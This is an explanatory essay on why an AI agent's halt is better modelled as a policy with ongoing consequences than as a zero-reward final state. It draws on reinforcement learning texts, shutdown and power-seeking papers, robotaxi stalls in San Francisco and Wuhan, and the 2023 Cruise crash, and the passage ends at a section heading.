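# What happens after an agent stops: why halting is not a final state with zero reward

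## The convention: a stopped agent in a final state with zero reward

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in an environment to reach a goal. Examples include the program that steers a driverless car, the controller of a robot arm, and a language model that moves money through software tools. Every agent eventually stops. It may finish its task, give up, break down, lose power or be switched off by a person. An agent *halts* when it issues no further commands, whatever the reason.

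Researchers usually use mathematical models to study how an agent should behave, including towards its own off switch. In many of these models, an agent that halts enters a final state, stays there forever and receives zero reward at every later moment. This convention began as bookkeeping, and it is sound for that purpose. But it can be badly wrong about a real machine. For example, when a car stops in its lane, traffic keeps arriving behind it.

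### The decision process and the return

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), describes it as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and observes a new state. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

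The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even when the task never ends. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows the policy.

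An infinite sum suits a controller that runs a factory process indefinitely, but the natural return for a game of chess or a trip through a maze is a sum that stops at the last step. To use one formula for both, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into an *absorbing state*, one that leads only to itself, and give it a reward of zero. If an episode yields +1, +1, +1 and then ends, adding zeros forever leaves the return unchanged, at 3 without discounting or 2.71 with γ = 0.9. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) describe termination as entering "an absorbing state that transitions only to itself and generates zero rewards thereafter".

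*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) defines a terminal state by these two properties and notes that every policy has zero value from that state on. This makes the convention popular with programmers, because a learning algorithm has nothing to learn about the state and a simulation can stop as soon as the agent reaches it.

Making the final state absorbing and setting its reward to zero are separate choices. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) gives the absorbing state a reward r at every step, so its value is r/(1 − γ). With r = −1 and γ = 0.99, the end of the episode has a value of −100.

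The absorbing state is also unnecessary. White (2016), in *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, calls it hypothetical, because in practice the software "teleports" the agent back to a start state. She instead leaves the environment unchanged and sets the discount to zero on the transition that ends the episode, which gives the same return. Ending the episode is then part of the objective, where the designer chooses which rewards to count, and the environment continues afterward.

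### Three assumptions in one

A modeller who represents a halt as an absorbing state with zero reward assumes that the world stops changing when the agent stops, that what follows is worth zero, and that this value is the same wherever the agent was when it stopped.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A halt might carry a reward of −3 in every state, which would make the reward uniform but not zero. Or the world might keep changing after a halt in ways that nobody cares about, in which case zero is the right reward even though nothing has frozen. Zero is also just one point on the reward scale, so adding a constant to all the other rewards changes how a halt compares with them.

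In AI safety theory, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) make the whole convention explicit. Their paper, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studies idealised agents whose probabilities for the next observation may sum to less than one. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying, after which it observes and does nothing. They then define death a second way, as an absorbing state with reward zero, and prove that any policy has the same value under both definitions. An agent of the first kind therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, so a modeller can adopt the convention without noticing, even if they never specify a reward for death.

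Later work keeps the final state but changes other details. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats the impossibility of escape as the key feature of a shutdown state. In the example world of *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the agent can choose a room on the left, a room on the right or a state of permanent shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives the shutdown state its own reward, which may be higher than that of any alternative, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adopts this set-up. The reward no longer has to be zero, but there is still only one shutdown state with one reward, so stopping in a bad place counts the same as stopping in a good one.

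Research on teams of agents has had to drop the assumption that the world freezes when an agent stops, because the rest of the team visibly carries on. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) consider robots that run out of battery before their teammates, and game characters that die so that their side can win. The usual method puts the stopped agent in an absorbing state of its own while the others continue to act in the environment, and the team's later rewards still count towards what the stopped agent did. Cohen and colleagues point out that the team may go on to succeed, fail or do neither, so one absorbing state represents very different futures and a learning algorithm receives widely scattered targets for its value. They consider giving each outcome its own absorbing state but find that this may not work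 either, because the outcome may be unknown when the agent stops, or may be a matter of degree. They instead drop absorbing states and estimate the team's prospects from the agents still active.

### Halting as a policy

The alternative is to leave the stopped agent in the world it was in. Halting is then one more policy, the policy of issuing no commands, and it has a value like any other:

V_halt(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], given that s₀ = s and the agent issues no further commands.

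R(sₜ) is the reward for the state at time t, and E is the expected value. V_halt(s) is the *value of halting*, and it depends on the *post-halt dynamics*, meaning how the world keeps changing after the agent halts. The zero-reward convention is the special case in which V_halt(s) = 0 for every state s.

Sutton and Barto's textbook treats whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and mechanical linkages. So when the commands stop, the arm, its load and its momentum are still in the model, and the function p still governs them.

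Safety research has also treated an interruption as a policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, in which an interrupted agent switches to a designated interruption policy and the process continues. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, adds a probability that the supervisor hands control back, so an interruption becomes an interval with a beginning and an end. A halt is the case where the interruption policy issues no commands and the supervisor never hands control back. The off-switch test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a very small example. When the agent enters a certain cell, it has a 50% chance of being held there until the episode ends, and it stays in the same world during that time, though nothing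 else on the grid moves.

A wrong value for halting does not always lead to a wrong decision. The agent should halt in state s if V_halt(s) is greater than C(s), the value of carrying on. Under the convention, it halts if zero is greater than C(s). The two rules disagree only when C(s) lies between zero and V_halt(s). If V_halt(s) is negative, the convention can make the agent halt when it should carry on. If V_halt(s) is positive, as when the agent's teammates are about to win, the convention can keep the agent going for too long.

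### A car in the lane and a car at the kerb

An example with invented numbers and no discounting shows the size of the effect. A driverless car has become uncertain about how to interpret its sensor readings. Driving on has an expected loss of 5, mostly from the chance of a collision.

Suppose the car stops in a traffic lane instead. It incurs a penalty of 1 per minute, for delaying other people and risking a collision, and someone clears it away with probability 0.05 each minute. Call the expected total penalty L. The current minute adds 1, and with probability 0.95 the car is in the same position a minute later, so L = 1 + 0.95L, which gives L = 20. At the kerb, the chance of clearance is the same but the penalty is only 0.05 per minute, so the expected total is 1.

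| Where the car is | Loss if it drives on | Loss if it stops, under the convention | Loss if it stops, with the wait modelled | Better choice with the wait modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 5 | 0 | 20 | Drive on |
| At the kerb | 5 | 0 | 1 | Stop |

Under the convention, the car should stop in both places, because a loss of 0 is better than a loss of 5. Once the model includes the wait, the car should stop only at the kerb.

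The result depends on the numbers. If someone cleared the lane in five minutes on average (a 20% chance each minute), the loss from stopping there would be 5 and the choice would be a tie. If the sensors were so bad that the loss from driving on was 30, the car should stop in the lane even with traffic. With a discount of γ = 0.8 per minute, the loss from stopping in the lane shrinks to about 4.2 and stopping is again the better choice, but only because such a steep discount gives little weight to the later minutes of a long wait.

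The convention causes another problem if the car can pull over. Suppose creeping from the lane to the kerb has a reward of −2. Waiting there adds −1, for a total of −3, which is better than either driving on or stopping in the lane. But under the convention, a stop at the kerb is worth no more than a stop in the lane, so the car would lose 2 units for no gain and should stop in the lane instead.

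The fuller model also has an absorbing state with zero reward, but the car enters that state when someone clears the car away rather than when it stops. After that, the incident adds no further penalty.

### When the convention does no harm

Zero reward after stopping is correct in a simulator that resets. Sutton and Barto justify using a single terminal state for all episodes by pointing out that each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. A simulated car that stops also has no later effects to account for, such as needing a tow. The same is true of games. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw when the game finishes, and the final position has no further consequences.

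A halt is also easy to handle when its penalty is known and uniform. In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office. If its battery runs flat while it is searching, it must shut down and wait for rescue, then resume with a full battery. Although the textbook sets the reward after the end of an episode to zero, it gives this stop a reward of −3. The model records only the battery level, so the penalty is the same in a quiet corner and in a busy doorway, which may be good enough for an office robot.

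In principle, one can keep the final state in every case by giving the agent a one-time reward of V_halt(s) when it enters that state. The agent then makes exactly the same decisions as in the fuller model. But finding V_halt(s) still requires someone to model what happens after the halt.

Tests of language-model agents fall somewhere between simulators and the real world. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave twelve language models the option of quitting in 144 risky tasks, while another language model simulated the bank, the smart lock or the medical record system. Quitting ended the task at once. With firm instructions on when to quit, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. In one of their examples, the agent finds two Bitcoin addresses in a note and stops before an irreversible transfer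 to ask which is right. It is hard to see how stopping there could do harm.

The safety score, however, depends on the tool calls the agent made. An agent that quits before making any gets the full 3 points, whatever its inaction would have led to. The emulated tools include traffic control and emergency dispatch, where doing nothing can be dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that quitting prevents rash actions, but much weaker evidence about how safe it is to leave a job half done, because the scoring largely treats inaction as safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that, beyond stopping an agent, whoever controls the environment in which it runs should reverse its effects there when necessary.

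### Tasks that end and recordings that break off

A closely related problem already arises in reinforcement learning. Programmers routinely cut training episodes short after a fixed number of steps, and Pardo and colleagues argue that this cutoff can mean two different things.

In some tasks the time limit is real, and nothing after it counts. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a world of two states. In the first, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every step from then on. With a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait until the last one and then jump, because the episode ends before the trap gives any negative reward. An agent can learn this only if it knows how much time remains, so the remaining time has to be part of the state. If the world continued, the same jump would be worth −98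 at γ = 0.99. A simulated one-legged robot, rewarded for distance over 300 steps, learned a similar strategy of throwing itself forward at the end, which made it fall.

In other tasks the time limit is only a convenience of training, and the task continues after training stops the episode. Many algorithms learn by *bootstrapping*: they correct the estimated value of one state by using the estimate for the next. When the task really ends, the target for the correction is the last reward, r, alone. At a time limit of this kind, Pardo and colleagues say, the target should be r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is the estimated value of the state in which the episode stopped. They call it a common mistake to use r alone in both cases. With the target they recommend, a one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million.

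When an agent halts in the real world, the right target is r + γV_halt(s′), where V_halt(s′) is the value of s′ for an agent that has stopped acting. Using r alone is wrong because the task has not ended, and using r + γv(s′) is wrong because v(s′) assumes the agent goes on acting. For the car that has just stopped in its lane, the value of what follows would be 0 if the task had ended and −5 if only the recording had been cut off, but the wait for someone to clear the road makes it −20.

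## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic

The car in the worked example waited alone, and someone was equally likely to clear it away in any minute. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, work in fleets that run the same software and rely on the same pool of people for help. When many of them stop at once, each stopped car can lengthen the wait for the others, so the value of halting for one car depends on how many others have halted.

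### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The cars drive themselves. When the software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote worker, who advises the car but does not steer it.

On that Saturday, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes the car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and it waits for an answer before moving. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days after the blackout, Waymo said it had set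 up these checks as a precaution in its early days on the road, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

They seemed to work for the first few hours of this outage. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said the first traffic signals went dark at about noon and reported no notable trouble at them in the early hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began arriving much faster than usual. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections with dark signals. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to a depot.

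The city's emergency services had met stalled cars well before that. Its transport agency, SFMTA, described three cases from fire department records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

- At 2:20 pm, the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking the way. Firefighters had to move it so that the units behind them could get in.
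- At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm, dispatchers sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue. The first arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. A dispatcher who called the hotline about it was still on hold at 5:53.

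Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46 pm. At 8:24 pm Mawakana wrote that all the places he had named were clear and that every car had either pulled over or was heading back to base. She added that pulling over was sometimes the better choice given the congestion. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained their messages, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reprints the Chronicle's report.

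A car at the kerb and a car stuck in a junction both carry no passengers, but the car at the kerb leaves room for a fire engine. The order to pull over therefore took account of where each car stopped, which the zero-reward convention ignores. The order came late, partly because Waymo wanted to finish trips already under way. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, gave that reason at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

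Waymo has since changed the software. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and an alert goes off inside the company when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that cars in a regional outage no longer need to ask for help at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

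### Seven thousand crossings and sixteen hundred stops

In its post, Waymo emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Its filing a month later included the number of stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, which the company had at first tried to keep confidential. The 829 Waymo cars that were in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 pm made 1,593 such stops. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Crews had to collect the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA.

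The 1,593 stops and 7,000 crossings can't be used to compute a failure rate. According to Waymo, some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, because the count can also include cars waiting behind another vehicle or at a crowded merge. Waymo adds that nobody can be sure a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. Some of the cars that crews collected had parked out of the way of traffic. The stops involved 829 cars, many of which stopped more than once, not the 1,500 stalled cars reported in SFCTA's summary of the hearing.

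A count of stops is also a poor measure of harm, because the harm depends on how long each stop lasts and what it blocks. A two-minute stop in a side street counts the same as a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the company's disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, making one transit vehicle 41 minutes late. According to city records, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A Fast Company investigation of hundreds of pages of city documents found that six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocked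 a road at Alamo Square, according to a summary by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site.

SFMTA cautions that its numbers are incomplete because city staff were busy with the emergency and recorded only some of the incidents. The blackout would have caused trouble even without robotaxis. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars. The evidence is good enough to establish that stopped cars delayed particular emergency crews, but not to determine the total harm from the stops.

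A robotaxi that is waiting for an answer has halted only temporarily, because its computer is still running and the car drives off when the answer comes. Until then, its software issues no command except to stay put, and what happens around the car follows the post-halt dynamics.

### Why the wait grows when many cars stop

A small team can look after a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and each has a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment, so eight need help on average. If these problems are independent, more than 20 cars will almost never need help at once, and a team of 20 is enough. But if a blackout raises each car's chance to 20%, the average rises to 160, and the same team is far too small. The halts have become *correlated*, meaning that they share a cause and tend to happen together.

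Waymo said in a February 2026 post that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only one team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car remotely, while the rest can only give advice.

A made-up example shows how the delay builds. If a team can answer 120 requests an hour and receives 100, hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises the rate to 200 an hour, the team is 80 requests behind after the first hour. Answering those takes 40 minutes, so the next car to send a request waits that long. After two hours at this rate, the wait is 80 minutes.

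If requests arrive at rate λ and the team answers them at a lower rate μ, a car that requests help after time t waits (λ/μ − 1)t. If the team answers 120 requests an hour, a car that requests help after an hour waits 40 minutes when 200 requests arrive an hour and 50 minutes when 220 do, so 10% more requests make the wait 25% longer.

Each request also delays the requests behind it. The team needs half a minute per answer, so a car that asks at the start of the busy hour gets its answer almost at once but delays each of the 200 later requests by half a minute, adding 100 minutes of waiting in total. A model of a single car would miss nearly all of this. To get the value of halting right, the state has to include the queue. In the earlier example, someone cleared the car from its lane after 20 minutes on average, and the loss was 20. If a backlog raises that average to 40 minutes, the loss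 doubles to 40, although nothing about the car or the lane has changed.

The calculation so far assumes that stopped cars do not block one another, but images from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is hard to arrange if the system treats each car as independent. Answering a request from the car at the back of a jam does not help until the car at the front has moved. Smith also speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make delays keep growing beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

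The queue grows faster as it gets longer because waiting cars block other robotaxis. Suppose each waiting car holds up enough traffic to cause half an extra request per hour from other robotaxis. With B cars waiting, the queue then grows by 80 + 0.5B cars per hour instead of 80.

| Time since the surge began | Wait for the next car, no blocking | Wait for the next car, with blocking |
|---|---|---|
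| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 2 hours | 80 minutes | 137 minutes |

This kind of queue also continues after its cause has ended. If the company stops taking rides after the first hour and requests fall to 60 an hour, the backlog of 80 shrinks by only 60 an hour and takes another 80 minutes to clear. SFMTA received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. That timing fits a backlog that was clearing slowly, though darkness and evening traffic may have contributed.

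In the example, removing 80 of the 200 hourly requests would stop the queue from growing, and so would adding enough staff to answer 80 more per hour. Waymo's software change removes requests. Waymo also told the city that it had set up a way to handle urgent problems first, which should help when one car traps others. Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* describes a state filing in which Tesla, a competitor, concluded that it should keep a human driver in the car. The driver can move a stuck car without waiting in a queue, but the taxi is then no longer driverless.

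### Fleets that fail together

San Francisco had seen stalled robotaxis years earlier. In slides dated 7 August 2023, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, the City and County of San Francisco warned that growing interference from driverless cars would undermine an already stretched fire service. A few days later, the state allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, to expand their paid services. The next night, about ten Cruise cars stopped together in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed a large event for overloading the mobile network. The cars all relied on that network, so they lost contact with their remote helpers at the same time when it slowed down.

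Several experts at first suspected the same cause in the 2025 blackout, but Waymo later attributed the delay to the number of requests. Either way, a company could have planned for a blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that "California loses power all the time".

More than 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, apparently because of a fault in their own system. The technology company Baidu operates hundreds of robotaxis there under the name Apollo Go. Police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*.

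One passenger's car stopped just after a corner, and a message on its screen said staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually got out. Other passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

A stop in such a place is worse than a stop at a dark junction. The road has no traffic lights and is meant for fast traffic, so other drivers do not expect a stationary car in a middle lane. The passengers are also at risk for as long as they wait. Nobody reported an injury, but the value of halting there was still not zero, because another vehicle could have hit a stopped car from behind. The remedy in San Francisco, more freedom to cross without asking, would not have helped if the driving system itself had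 failed. In that case, only a backup that can still bring the car to the side of the road, or people who can reach it quickly, would make it safer.

### Cars that waited until they could no longer leave

On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures trapped Waymo's cars as crowds headed home after watching fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reported that some stood still for so long that their batteries ran flat. It put the number of cars affected at around a dozen, while *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) described dozens that stalled and several that ran out of charge. Tow trucks had to remove the cars that ran out of charge.

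Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the jam and that its roadside team had worked quickly to clear its cars, as quoted in *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. Bystanders, however, described Waymo cars in long lines, across the road and stuck in a roundabout. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor took the matter up with the state.

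Waiting can change the condition of the car as well as the traffic, because an electric robotaxi's computers and sensors use power while it stands still. Suppose a car has 6 kilowatt-hours left, needs 3 to reach its depot and uses 1.5 an hour while waiting. If it waits more than two hours, it can no longer reach the depot under its own power, and after four hours it cannot move at all. The stop therefore causes only a short delay if the road clears in the first hour, but if the road clears in the fifth, the car is stranded and blocks traffic itself.

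The value of a temporary stop includes the value of being able to leave later, which the car loses if its battery runs out. A car with an empty battery comes close to the absorbing state of the standard model, since it stays there until somebody intervenes. But it reaches that state only after hours of waiting, and it keeps blocking the road until a tow truck can get through the same traffic. A planner that modelled the wait would track the battery level and look for a place to park while the car still had enough charge to get there.

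### What driving on would have risked

Waymo mainly responds to its critics by citing its overall safety record. At the March hearing, Michael Magee, the company's government relations director for California, said its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. The figure comes from the company, but it should be taken seriously because serious crashes are probably the largest harm a taxi fleet can do. Some of the reduction may come from the same caution that kept cars stopped at dark junctions.

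The figure does not settle whether waiting was the right choice that evening, because Waymo can be right about its crashes and still have a bad rule for blackouts. A crash rate leaves out the patient whose ambulance came 40 minutes late, unless the delay also led to a crash. It is also an average over all of Waymo's driving, most of it on ordinary days. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a 2026 CNN investigation, which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also create new problems for emergency crews.

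William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the cars' driving. He told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to cross without the extra check. Waymo's 7,000 crossings offer some support for this view, but they include easy cases, in which the software was confident, and cases in which a remote worker had confirmed that the car could go. They are weak evidence about the doubtful crossings that left cars waiting, perhaps with pedestrians all over the road. A passenger told Fortune (2025) that at one such place, with the lights out, so many people were crossing that he thought the car did not know what to do. He tried to reach Waymo's customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and decided to get out.

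Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes and how long it takes. Suppose that it prevents one collision in every 10,000 doubtful crossings, and that a collision is as bad as a lane blocked for 100,000 minutes. The check then justifies a wait of up to ten minutes. A ten-second wait is well within that limit, but a 40-minute wait does four times as much harm as the check prevents, even without counting the delay to other cars in the queue. If a typical collision were ten times as bad, because it would probably kill someone, even a 40-minute wait would be justified. Waymo now lets cars skip the check in a known blackout, which suggests the company thinks the check was doing more harm than good in those conditions.

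Stopping is still sometimes better than driving on, as it would have been for at least two Waymo cars that drove over lit fireworks in the road on 4 July. One had passengers inside. The other was empty and caught fire. Nobody was hurt in either case.

Floods pose the same choice but carry a more serious risk, because a car that misjudges the depth of the water may lose the ability to drive. Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled its software and suspended some services after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Campbell (2026) reported on 18 November 2026, in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, that the company had paused its service in San Francisco because several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and had caused traffic jams. Stopping is very likely the right decision for a single car facing water of unknown depth.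 A fleet operator also has to plan for the traffic behind that car, and can do so by pausing service when the storm begins, while the cars can still reach a kerb or a depot.

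## Cruise, October 2023, and the minimal risk condition

Moving a stopped car to the side of the road can prevent the harm it causes by blocking a lane. Cruise, whose robotaxis had blocked traffic in North Beach in August 2023, programmed its cars to pull over after many kinds of collision. On 2 October 2023, one of them ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

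Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why the car behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Much of their content is still damaging to the company.

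### The collision and the two stops

At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Market Street. When the light changed, both set off across the junction. A woman then began to cross on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her without braking. It carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

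Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the Cruise car's own data:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's first contact with her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet before the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
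| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop, with her beneath it |

To avoid touching her, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, at the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent doubts that a reasonable human driver could have avoided the collision, and says it may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That seems inconsistent with its own figures, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking. On the dragging, however, Exponent concludes that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

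Cruise told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car did stop, for about a twentieth of a second, but Cruise's account left out the seven seconds that followed. The communications team had drafted the line before it knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, the team kept giving it to reporters on 3 October, after senior managers had discussed what had happened.

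### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it and how severe the impact seemed. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop.

The software worked out the point of impact from the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. But the woman was so low and so close to the car that its laser sensors (lidar) detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and triggered a milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. It had not recognised her as a person, but this did not affect the response, because it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

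The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another. The car apparently would not have moved if the map had been right, or if the software had recorded a frontal impact and so ordered an emergency stop.

The software never recognised that the car was dragging someone. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The manoeuvre ended when a check on the car's own condition found that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over.

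The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, then lost her in the last seconds before contact. Koopman compares this to forgetting that she was there. Because the software did not register a person under the car, it treated pulling over as a small, low-speed manoeuvre, and a better model of the traffic would not have corrected that error.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that, with an update, the car would have stayed where it was. An earlier version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the accident. The estimated rates imply between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions over that distance, so the accident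 is weak evidence that the true rate was at the high end of the range or above it.

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, closed its investigation fifteen months after the accident. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the recall as addressing the car's behaviour after a collision and notes that Cruise had since gone out of business.

### What staying and moving would each have led to

If the car had stayed at its first stop, it would have blocked one of two southbound lanes at night, and another vehicle could have run into it. Pulling over is usually sensible after a light scrape along the side. Cruise had good reason to worry about blocked lanes, and Koopman suggests public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed its engineers towards a design that moves the car away quickly.

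Pulling over is dangerous if someone might be under the car. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for a remote worker after any collision it detects. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds. One of them later said they saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, but that the car was already pulling over.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little harm the wait does. Suppose again that blocking a lane does 1 unit of harm per minute, and that dragging a person is as bad as blocking a lane for 100,000 minutes. Waiting half a minute then does 0.5 units of harm. If the remote worker would notice a person under the car, that wait is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 1 in 200,000. For a ten-minute wait, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. The chance was surely far higher for a car that had just hit something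 its software treated as a possible pedestrian, so waiting would have been right even with a long queue for remote help, as in the blackout of 2025.

The car came to its final stop with a tyre on at least one of the woman's legs, according to Koopman. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the collision and asked a remote worker, through the car, to keep it in place while they freed her. During those minutes the value of halting was very low because she lay injured under the car, but moving again would probably have been worse.

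It is hard to tell which injuries came from the two impacts and which from the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, wrote that the pull-over raised the risk of further injury and may have caused some. Koopman has no doubt that it made the pedestrian's injuries much worse.

### Least risk and acceptable risk

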